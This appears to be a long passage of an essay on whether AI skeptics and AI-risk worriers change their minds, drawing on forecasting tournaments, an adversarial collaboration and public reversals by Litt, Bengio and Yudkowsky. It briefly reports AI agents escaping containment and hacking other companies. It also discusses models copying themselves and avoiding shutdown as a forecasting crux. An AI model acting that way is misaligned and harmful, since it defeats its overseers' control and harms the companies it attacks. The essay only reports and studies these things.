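The mathematics task is the clearest example. Within a week of the post, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Its model had checked the solution in the proof-checking language Lean. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers. Neither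 achievement is the agreed test, which uses published papers, but it would still be surprising if systems that can do this could not translate most ordinary proofs.

Marcus can defend "approximately zero" by reading words such as "reliably" so strictly that a system fails the task if it sometimes invents a legal case. The judges may read them the same way. But a strict reading also hides progress, since a system that fails once in a thousand attempts gets the same mark as one that fails every time. To show that he is following the evidence, Marcus could publish a score for each task instead of a total.

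### Language models and "normal technology"

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, was an AI lab insider until he left Meta around the end of 2025 to start his own AI company. In a 2022 podcast he said that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. LeCun kept his broader view that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence, and in January 2026 he told the Financial Times that they were a dead end on the way to superintelligence. His company is developing an alternative, so he now has a financial reason to want this view to be true.

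The linguist Emily Bender made a similar mistake. In a 2020 paper, she and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean. They showed that GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals" and argued that no pure language model could. GPT-3, released the same year, could add two-digit numbers. Bender still denies that chatbots understand anything. In *The AI Con*, her 2025 book with Alex Hanna, she describes them as machines that extrude synthetic text and treats predictions of doom as another form of hype.

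LeCun and Bender had presented their examples as things language models could not learn to do. When the models did them, each had reason to become somewhat less confident in the theory behind the example. Both could still say that the failed example was only an illustration. A correct answer doesn't settle whether a machine understands the question, and a chatbot that knows about tables may still fall well short of a person.

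Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made it easier to see what evidence would count against their view. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the two Princeton computer scientists argued that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They also think that people can remain in control of AI, which makes them risk skeptics as well. Later that year, in a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo and other *AI 2027* forecasters, they accepted that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future.

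In the same statement, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would soon score near the maximum on most existing benchmarks, so they can accept excellent test results without inventing an excuse. Evidence about adoption matters more for their view, and it is mixed. Marcus noted in September 2026 that the San Francisco Fed's latest productivity estimates were poor, which fits slow adoption. METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic fits slow adoption less well, at least inside the labs.

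### Do skeptics keep moving the test?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks many prominent AI skeptics have hardened. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalled that twenty years earlier, even his most conservative colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and when AI solved major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Millennium ones. He wrote that these things had happened by September 2026.

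Aaronson accused skeptics of playing a "shell game" in which they respond to each dramatic AI achievement by claiming nobody ever denied it was possible, then name another that would change their minds. He included himself among those who had been wrong, and he credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with being right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes.

His charge applies only to people who set the earlier test themselves. A group of skeptics can appear to change its test because its members hold different views. For example, one skeptic may have said in 2006 that an AI solving a Millennium problem would convince him. Another, who never thought mathematics was a good measure of general intelligence, can remain unconvinced in 2026 without having changed her position.

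A skeptic can also accept a result but reject what other people infer from it. Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the achievement "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and he and Claude had relied on Lean and its huge library of formal mathematics. Fields such as medicine have no equivalent, so Marcus doubted that the method would work as well there.

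Marcus's response is consistent with his position in 2024, when he predicted that AI would make more progress where software can verify the answer. The Brundage bet, from the same year, already required Nobel-level discoveries to involve little or no human help. His comparison of the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while people use Claude for many other kinds of work.

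A skeptic may be right that solving a famous mathematical problem does not prove general AI is coming, yet still need to become much less confident that it isn't. Suppose she is 90% sure that current methods will not lead to general AI within ten years. She also thinks AI is four times as likely to solve such a problem this year if she is wrong as if she is right. If AI solves one, her odds of being right should fall from 9:1 to 9:4, which leaves her 69% sure.

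If two more results surprise her just as much, her confidence should drop to 36% and then to 12%. She would miss this if she only asked whether each result proved her wrong. In practice, the later results should lower her confidence by less than this, because an AI that has solved one famous problem is more likely to solve another whichever view is correct. But they should still lower it somewhat, and a skeptic who says the same thing after each result has probably stopped considering their combined effect.

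### Why the skeptics' mistakes are easier to see

Marcus doubts that AI will cause human extinction in the near future, although he thinks it is already doing harm. After Jacob Coxon warned that humanity might not survive the decade, Marcus (2026) told readers of *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* not to worry about that scenario. He accepted that people at the labs really believe in it, and that superintelligence will presumably arrive one day. But he had never seen anyone explain convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would kill every person. He also argued that a decade of such warnings had mostly made the AI companies richer.

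Marcus's claim about 2030 will be hard to test even when the date arrives, because survival would be only weak evidence for his view and nobody would be left to check it after an extinction. Suppose a pessimist gives a 20% chance of extinction by then, and Marcus gives almost none. If people are still here, that favours Marcus by only 1.25 to 1, because the pessimist also gave survival an 80% chance.

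Claims about capability are much easier to score. Zitron named a price that he said Cursor could not reach, and within about two years it had sold for six times as much. A single demonstration can refute a skeptic who says that AI can't do something. Advocates also make claims about capability, but no number of uneventful years can refute their central warning.

Whether skeptics or people who predicted breakthroughs look wrong also depends on how fast AI progressed that year. For example, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marked this false, but a later OpenAI model solved one about eight months after the deadline. An audit at the end of 2025 would have counted against McLau and in favour of someone who thought such a solution was fifty years away.

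Skeptics therefore have more visible misses at the end of 2026, but this doesn't show that they harden more than advocates do. It would be fairer to compare how people on each side handled the same kind of mistake. Zitron has explained his missed dates less openly than the *AI 2027* forecasters explained theirs, but he is one commentator and they are one small group. Someone who compared Brooks's annual reviews with Yudkowsky's defence of his 2007 essay might conclude that skeptics are more careful.

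## Do the two sides move when they argue under controlled conditions?

Both sides barely changed their forecasts when researchers had them argue about AI risk for weeks or months, in 2022 and again in 2023. The clearest change was that some people worried about AI became less worried, often because of the news. Most participants had no known public position to defend, so public commitment can't explain their failure to agree.

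### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. Some questions were about the next few years and others about 2100.

Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then debated in separate online groups. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated again before making new individual forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that most participants spent dozens of hours on this. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

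The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

That would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal Bayesian reasoners, who would normally revise an estimate after learning that capable people strongly disagreed with it. Karger and his co-authors, who include Philip Tetlock, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more when they are less likely to be embarrassed by the result. Forecasters run less risk of embarrassment when predicting 2100 than when predicting next year, because nobody can check the forecast for decades.

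Two findings fit this explanation. People who strongly believed in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

The first finding can be explained without self-persuasion, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second is harder to explain without it, because the participants had months to learn what others thought. But people often assume that others agree with them, even on subjects they have never argued about. Neither finding shows that arguing made anyone's forecasts more extreme.

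Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, said in an interview that participants' beliefs about different risks were correlated (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The correlation may reflect a general view of how fragile the world is, which a person could have held long before hearing about AI risk.

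### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried researchers

Critics of the tournament thought its participants had not engaged properly with the arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many had barely encountered the case that AI could cause human extinction. Peter McCluskey, who took part, wrote that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten smart people could think recent AI progress was hype, and he had not been ready to argue with them.

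The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a version of which appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

The researchers chose 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of these concerned participants. The researchers also wanted collaborative people, so both groups were probably more open to the other side than typical advocates are.

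The participants debated on a private forum for eight weeks and met an opponent by video every two weeks. In these calls, each had to summarise the other's views. The skeptics also questioned AI risk experts and read a series of essays arguing for concern. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

At the beginning and end, everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

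| Forecast of catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| People who raised their forecast | 5, plus 1 correcting a typo | 0 |
| People who lowered their forecast | 4 | 6 |

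The skeptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell, so they didn't clearly move in either direction. The concerned group became less worried, but probably not mainly because of the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts gave this as a reason, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Another lowered theirs because they had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose.

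The concerned participants therefore did not become more extreme over eight weeks of argument, whereas debaters moved toward their assigned side after preparing a speech for 15 minutes. Having to summarise an opponent's case may have prevented the same effect in the eight-week study, or the encouraging news may have hidden it. That study had no comparison group that could show which.

### A crux that closes 5% of the gap

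Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. Together they came up with about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether the evaluation group METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

Two participants, who appear in the study under the aliases Blake and Yael, illustrate how much this would help. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, while Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5%. If they didn't, she would go down to 19.4%. Blake would stay at about 0.2% either way. The gap would therefore become 30.3 points or 19.2 points. Combining their two forecasts gives a 22.2% chance that evaluators find the abilities,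 so the expected gap is

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7

or about one point less than before. The study's own calculation gives a reduction of 1.2 points, about 5% of the gap.

Most of the expected agreement comes from the possibility that evaluators find nothing and people like Yael become less worried. The median skeptic would still move a long way, from 0.1% to 1%, if evaluators found the abilities, but saw only a 1% chance of that happening.

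In 2026, AI agents escaped inside OpenAI and hacked other companies, which is close to part of what this question describes. The incident doesn't settle the question, because an evaluator has to conclude that models have all three abilities. But new forecasts from the same 22 people would show whether the skeptics react to such evidence as they said they would.

People can be bad at predicting what would change their minds, and when they are, a crux is a less useful test of open-mindedness. Concerned participants often said new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet some then lowered those forecasts substantially when politicians merely began paying attention. The psychologists who reconsidered famous experiments predicted their own revisions much better.

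Each side also gave little weight to the other's experts. The most important question for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried about AI. One of the most important for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, would halve their estimates of the risk, but that would not have changed the median skeptic's forecast at all.

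This could be group loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants expected people they trusted to change their minds only for good reasons. Either way, people who distrust their opponents' judgement will learn little from hearing that those opponents disagree.

### The next thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being. The table shows each group's median forecast of the probability that AI would cause at least one of these harms. Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole period.

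| Period | Concerned participants | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Much of the dispute was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The skeptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind and that society would adopt AI slowly.

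Many of the skeptics still found the danger serious. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Someone who knows only that a forecaster is a skeptic may underestimate how concerned that forecaster is.

The groups nearly agreed partly because the forecast combined extinction with other harms. They remained far apart on extinction itself. Even so, the result doesn't fit easily with the idea that people become more one-sided when they are less likely to be embarrassed. Nobody in the study will be around to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast about the year 3000, yet the groups differed most about this century. Perhaps people defend a view most strongly on questions they have already argued about, and few have had to argue about the year 3000.

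### What this says about public commitment

The researchers selected the 22 people for their strong disagreement, so the study can show only what happened when they argued, not how they came to disagree.

The aliases also make it impossible to count how many participants had argued about AI in public. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, who are known for their accuracy rather than for a position on AI. Some of the safety researchers may have had more to lose by changing their minds, since their careers depended on the danger being real, but researching AI safety doesn't necessarily involve campaigning about it.

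In both studies, participants made a milder kind of commitment by giving a forecast before they debated the other side. Tetlock's 1989 experiment suggests that this could have made them more defensive, since they expected to face an opponent. Their aliases hid them from readers, but not from the opponent on a video call. The researchers could have tested the effect of public commitment by randomly assigning some participants to publish their first forecast under their own names.

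Without such a test, a well-known advocate's failure to change their mind is only weak evidence that public commitment is responsible. These participants also barely changed their views, even though they had agreed to listen and most had little reputation at stake.

Scholars who have publicly defended a theory sometimes report changing their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers in other fields who had completed adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, for example that each theory had evolved a little. These are self-reports, and they exclude people whose collaborations fell apart. The surveyed scholars could also run experiments together, whereas the AI forecasters mostly had only arguments to exchange.

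### Other reasons for the stalemate

The two sides may instead start from different premises. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, including 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic ones. When they paired pessimistic with optimistic conclusions from different speakers, 82% of the pairs were contradictory, compared with 37% for employment and 26% for human relationships.

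Differences in values or in views of current facts rarely explained the guests' disagreements about existential risk. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

Many of these guests had taken public positions, so they resemble the outsiders in this debate more than the forecasters do. However, the study covers only the reasoning they expressed, and about three quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the AI models had to fill in. Different premises also don't rule out self-persuasion, because a speaker who has defended a conclusion for years may have adopted some of his premises while defending it.

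Another possibility is that skeptics don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than its name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gain resources. The experts least familiar with such ideas were the least concerned.

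Learning about AI safety may make people more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about it. Only about 10% of the experts whom Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers who replied came from a single fellowship programme. The most concerned experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so each side could accuse the other of ignorance.

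Unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments can't explain much of the disagreement in the 2023 study. The skeptics had spent weeks reading the arguments, and several listed instrumental convergence among the other side's best. Both groups could summarise their opponents' case well. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he had seen no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 had not.

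The two groups also gave different weight to theory. Skeptics distrusted long chains of reasoning about events nobody has seen and preferred to start from how slowly the world usually changes. Concerned participants thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as superhuman AI.

One of them described how this leads to opposite forecasts. A skeptic lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while a worried person lists the things that must go right for it to survive. Suppose each list has five independent items with a 50% chance apiece. The chance of all five happening is

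0.5⁵ = 0.03

or 3%. The skeptic concludes that there is a 3% chance of extinction, and the worried person that there is a 3% chance of survival. Neither has made an arithmetical mistake, and more facts about today's AI wouldn't tell them which list to start from.

This explains the stalemate better than unfamiliarity does, but it doesn't explain why people prefer one way of reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute says in its summary of the study that motives unrelated to evidence may play a part. It also noticed that the skeptics met deadlines more often and spent longer on each question, which might reflect a difference in personality. Years of presenting a theoretical case could also lead someone to trust theory more, but the study did not test this.

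### An evening at Harvard

People who have thought less about AI risk change their minds more easily. In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and then took questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered anonymous surveys both before and after. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded (Kestin and Soares 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

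| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject. The average estimate across all 89 rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

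Most of the experts may have kept their views because they already knew the arguments, rather than because they had hardened. An argument gives a newcomer a reason to change her mind, but not someone who already knows it. All the groups gave similar estimates before the event, so the experts did not start out more extreme. There were also only ten experts, and the two who changed their estimates moved away from the speaker's position.

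The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some people may have felt they ought to give a higher answer afterwards. Soares was the main speaker and also co-wrote the study, and there was no comparison group. Attendees also became more confident, especially the newcomers. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of genuine belief change, but an hour spent mostly hearing one side's case could increase confidence whether or not that side is right.

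### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, counting each part of a question separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results. Both groups had underestimated AI, and superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

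| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by about 3.7 to 1. The four results shouldn't count as separate confirmations, because the same rapid improvement in language models drove them all. They are still relevant to the dispute about risk, since the skeptics in the 2023 study were less worried partly because they expected AI to take centuries to displace people, and most of them came from the group that had underestimated AI progress more.

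Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Experts were further off on climate technology, for example. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups also did worse than a simple forecast of no change.

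The forecasters who were most accurate on short-range questions were not reliably more or less worried about risks by 2100 than the others, so their record doesn't show which side judges the long-term danger better.

The results also complicate the finding that people who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts only about the distant future. They may have been careful about the next few years because they knew someone would check their forecasts. Bolder forecasts would have scored better on these four questions.

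More results will arrive in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

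## Who has reversed in public, and what made it possible?

Several people with a well-known position on AI have publicly given it up. Their reversals are the main evidence against a strong hardening effect, in which arguing for a view makes people nearly immune to contrary evidence. They don't rule out a weaker effect, in which commitment delays a change of mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible, thinks commitment delayed his own change of mind.

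### Daniel Litt concedes a bet

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, has evaluated AI models for years and had a reputation for pushing back against hype, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). On X in March 2025, he mocked the boldest forecasts, joking that AI would soon smell flowers for people and then be the flower too. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, proposed a bet in reply.

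Besiroglu bet that by March 2030, AI would be able to write papers in number theory as good as those in the 2025 issues of the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. As Besiroglu (2025) explained in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, the AI would have to work without detailed mathematical guidance and spend at most $100,000 on computing per paper. Litt would be the judge. Besiroglu staked $250, and Litt agreed to pay three times as much if he lost, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. At those odds, Litt should have accepted only if he thought AI's chance of success was below

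250 / (250 + 750) = 0.25

or 25%. He wrote at the time that AI would quite likely be involved in such a paper by 2030, but was quite unlikely to produce one on its own.

Litt was still cautious that July. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted, he asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not." He pointed out that Mathematical Olympiad contestants average an hour and a half per problem, while high-quality research takes months or years. But he allowed that some of AI's weaknesses, such as poor long-term planning, might soon disappear.

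By February 2026 he expected to lose the bet. If he had started below 25% and was now above 50%, he had treated the year's evidence as favouring Besiroglu by at least 3 to 1. He also admitted that he had misjudged the models that already existed, and thought this had shown more in the mood of his comments than in their content. A reader who checked only his predictions would have missed that mistake, because mood can't be checked on a set date as a prediction can. His admission fits a weak result from the experiment, in which students who had only circled words drifted further than those who had given numbers.

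Litt conceded in early August, 17 months into a five-year bet. OpenAI had just announced that its new model, Astra, had produced significant results on several long-standing mathematical problems. Litt told Be Giant that AI had not yet met the terms but that he expected it to very soon.

He gave two main reasons for having been wrong. He had assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models turned out to be very good at a small part of what mathematicians do. He had also thought the models lacked abilities that would take a long time to develop. Some of those abilities came sooner than he expected, and the models didn't need others because they could compensate with superhuman strengths elsewhere.

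Litt conceded in 2026, though nobody could have forced him to. He was the judge, he had more than three years left, and a strict reading of "autonomously" might have let him delay conceding. Still, the concession cost him only $750. He still said that people had dramatically overhyped the models of early 2025, though he thought many of their claims had since come true. That could be a way of saving face, but he completely gave up the forecast he had bet on.

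### Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, had decades of work at stake. He began research in 1986 and helped develop the methods behind today's AI. In 2023 he signed a letter calling for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. That August, he described what had kept him from taking the danger seriously in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*.

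Yoshua Bengio had known the arguments for years. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which warns that people could lose control of superhuman AI, and understood it without changing his mind about his own work. He believed human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to benefit greatly before any danger arrived, and thought it would be difficult to design safeguards for machines nobody yet knew how to build. He was glad other people studied AI safety but carried on with his research, "somehow looking the other way".

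When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him. He had argued in his own papers that such systems were missing something they needed in order to reason. But GPT-4 then showed visible progress on deliberate reasoning, although he thought OpenAI had probably changed little beyond using more computing power and more or better data. He changed his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

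Bengio doesn't think a lack of evidence fully explains his delay in accepting the danger. Accepting it meant asking whether his life's work might be harmful, and he thinks people in that position tend to take comfort in reassuring arguments. In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb.

Bengio describes avoiding a subject, whereas self-persuasion would mean he had argued himself into a view about it. He also does not say that earlier public statements held him back. His public work on AI policy may have made the change easier. He had helped produce the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, so he was already on record as wanting safeguards and could ask for stronger ones without contradicting himself.

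According to *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*, Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, and he went public with his anxiety before Bengio did. Bengio found one of Hinton's arguments important. In a talk at Cambridge in May 2023, Hinton said that machines built on the same principles as human intelligence would automatically surpass it, because computers calculate exactly and can share what they have learned far faster than people can. Bengio notes that speech carries about 39 bits per second.

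These advantages of computers were familiar long before 2023, so they can't by themselves explain why either man became alarmed that year. Bengio's use of the argument also means the two reversals were not independent. Counting them as two experts separately reaching the same conclusion overstates the evidence, both about AI and about how easily experts change their minds.

### Yudkowsky's first position

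On November 18, 1996, the 17-year-old Yudkowsky announced a web page that offered readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The Singularity was the predicted point at which minds smarter than ours would transform the world. He posted a plan for reaching it to three mailing lists on January 1, 2000, and his institute, now called MIRI, was founded that July, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He saw little danger in this because he believed a superintelligence would understand what was right better than people do, and would therefore do it.

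In a series of essays in 2008, Yudkowsky described how he had abandoned this view. He recalled in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that his first doubt came in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might not want an AI to kill them even if life turned out to have no meaning. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helped him for altruistic reasons should not have reason to regret it. Thinking about a donor's interests thus led him to question the plan the donor was funding, even though donors are an obvious source of audience capture.

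He began to work on making AI safe, but only as a contingency plan. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he wrote that this helped him doubt his original theory, because the project would no longer collapse if the theory was wrong. He could admit a 10% chance that he was mistaken, and then 20%. Each small concession also gave him time to find new reasons for doing what he had wanted to do anyway. In 2001 he still intended to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money.

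Yudkowsky blamed this partly on an instinct to preserve "any position that we have publicly argued for" and avoid the humiliation of being wrong. He thought the instinct had influenced him gently but had still done more than enough damage.

Yudkowsky's complaint about small concessions doesn't rule out revising estimates gradually, which is good forecasting practice and is what the *AI 2027* team and Litt both did. Yudkowsky's mistake was to keep the same plan while his confidence in it fell. Someone whose estimate moves by a few points each month can avoid this by asking now and then whether she would choose the same plan if she were starting today.

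Yudkowsky finally gave up his old view in 2002 because of a science fiction story he was trying to write, in which a physical effect, rather than a mind, forced the future into a narrow range of outcomes. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he explained that this led him to think of intelligence as a process that steers the future toward whatever goal it has been given, good or bad. He then saw that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity, and wondered how he had missed this for six years.

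No experiment or critic forced this conclusion on him. He said he had felt free to play with the idea because it was "just a story". He had never defended the story to anyone, so he may have felt able to follow its logic without threatening his reputation. This is a guess, and he may simply have needed the right concept.

He gave other reasons for the delay. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that AI researchers who admitted they were not ready to write code lost status, and that he had absorbed this attitude. Above all, he had never really felt that the future could go wrong. Public argument was therefore one cause among several, and he didn't claim it was the largest.

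In a 2004 email, Yudkowsky came close to describing self-persuasion. He warned a man writing for investors that he would develop clever arguments "for persuading them (and yourself)" and lose sight of what mattered. Earlier in the email, he discussed his own mistake of believing that a very intelligent machine would be good. He said he would have made it even if people on a mailing list had not argued with him about it. But he suspected he would have avoided it if his parents and others had not kept telling him, years earlier, that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. In his account, arguing against them had prepared him to make the mistake.

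If he is right, he formed the belief in private arguments at home, and his public commitment only made it harder to give up. But his memory is unreliable. He admitted in 2008 that people who were there had already corrected him once, and that he was unsure of the order of events or even the years. He was also telling the story to teach readers how to reason, which may have made it neater.

Converts' accounts have another weakness. People who change their minds need to explain their old error and often blame their own psychology, but they tend to credit the new belief to evidence or insight. Bengio partly avoided this by writing that biases were probably still affecting his thinking after he changed his mind.

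### What the reversals have in common

Litt's reversal was unusually clear because he had agreed to a test in advance, which gave him a definite forecast to withdraw. Bengio and Yudkowsky reversed without having agreed to such a test, so one evidently isn't necessary. A bet may do more to show others that someone has changed his mind than to help him change it.

First-hand use of the systems probably mattered more. Litt had evaluated models for years, and Bengio went looking for ChatGPT's failures. His first search supported what he already believed, and he became impressed only as he saw more of what the model could do. A skeptic who tries a model once and stops after finding a mistake would keep Bengio's original opinion.

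Masoud Kamgarpour, another mathematician, wrote in 2026 that he had been wrong to think AI was all hype. He is a useful comparison for Litt because he had little public commitment to that view. Both worked in the field where AI was improving most, and both had acknowledged their error by the end of 2026. If public commitment had strongly hardened Litt's view, we might expect him to have reversed much later than someone like Kamgarpour. But two people are too few to measure a delay, and Litt's habit of testing models may have offset any effect of his reputation.

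Yudkowsky took about six years to change his mind, by his own count, while Bengio took a winter and much of a spring. The difference may have little to do with Yudkowsky's public commitment to his earlier view, because Bengio could talk to a powerful AI and Yudkowsky had none to try in 2002.

Income was a smaller obstacle for most of these people than it is for many commentators. Litt and Bengio had university posts that didn't depend on AI being weak or safe, and Hinton left his company. Litt even saw an opportunity for his profession, since somebody has to read and understand AI's results. Yudkowsky is the exception. He worked for an institute that existed to build superintelligence, but he could stay there and change its purpose. None of the four had subscribers paying him to defend the opinion he gave up.

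Bengio and Hinton also had allies ready to welcome them. In May 2023 they were the lead signatories of a statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Hundreds of researchers and other notable figures signed it, and the heads of the top AI labs came next on the list, according to Obsolete. Yudkowsky had far fewer allies in 2002, when he expected other AI researchers to think less of him for saying he wasn't ready. A welcoming audience makes it easier to announce a reversal, but it may also reward people for exaggerating one.

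### The reversals nobody sees

We can't infer from public reversals how often committed people change their minds. Suppose 1,000 people have taken a public position on AI and ten of them announce that they were wrong. We would see those ten announcements whether another 400 had quietly changed their minds and begun writing about something else, or all the other 990 had seen the same evidence and refused to reconsider. Commitment would barely deter people from changing their minds in the first case, but would strongly deter them in the second.

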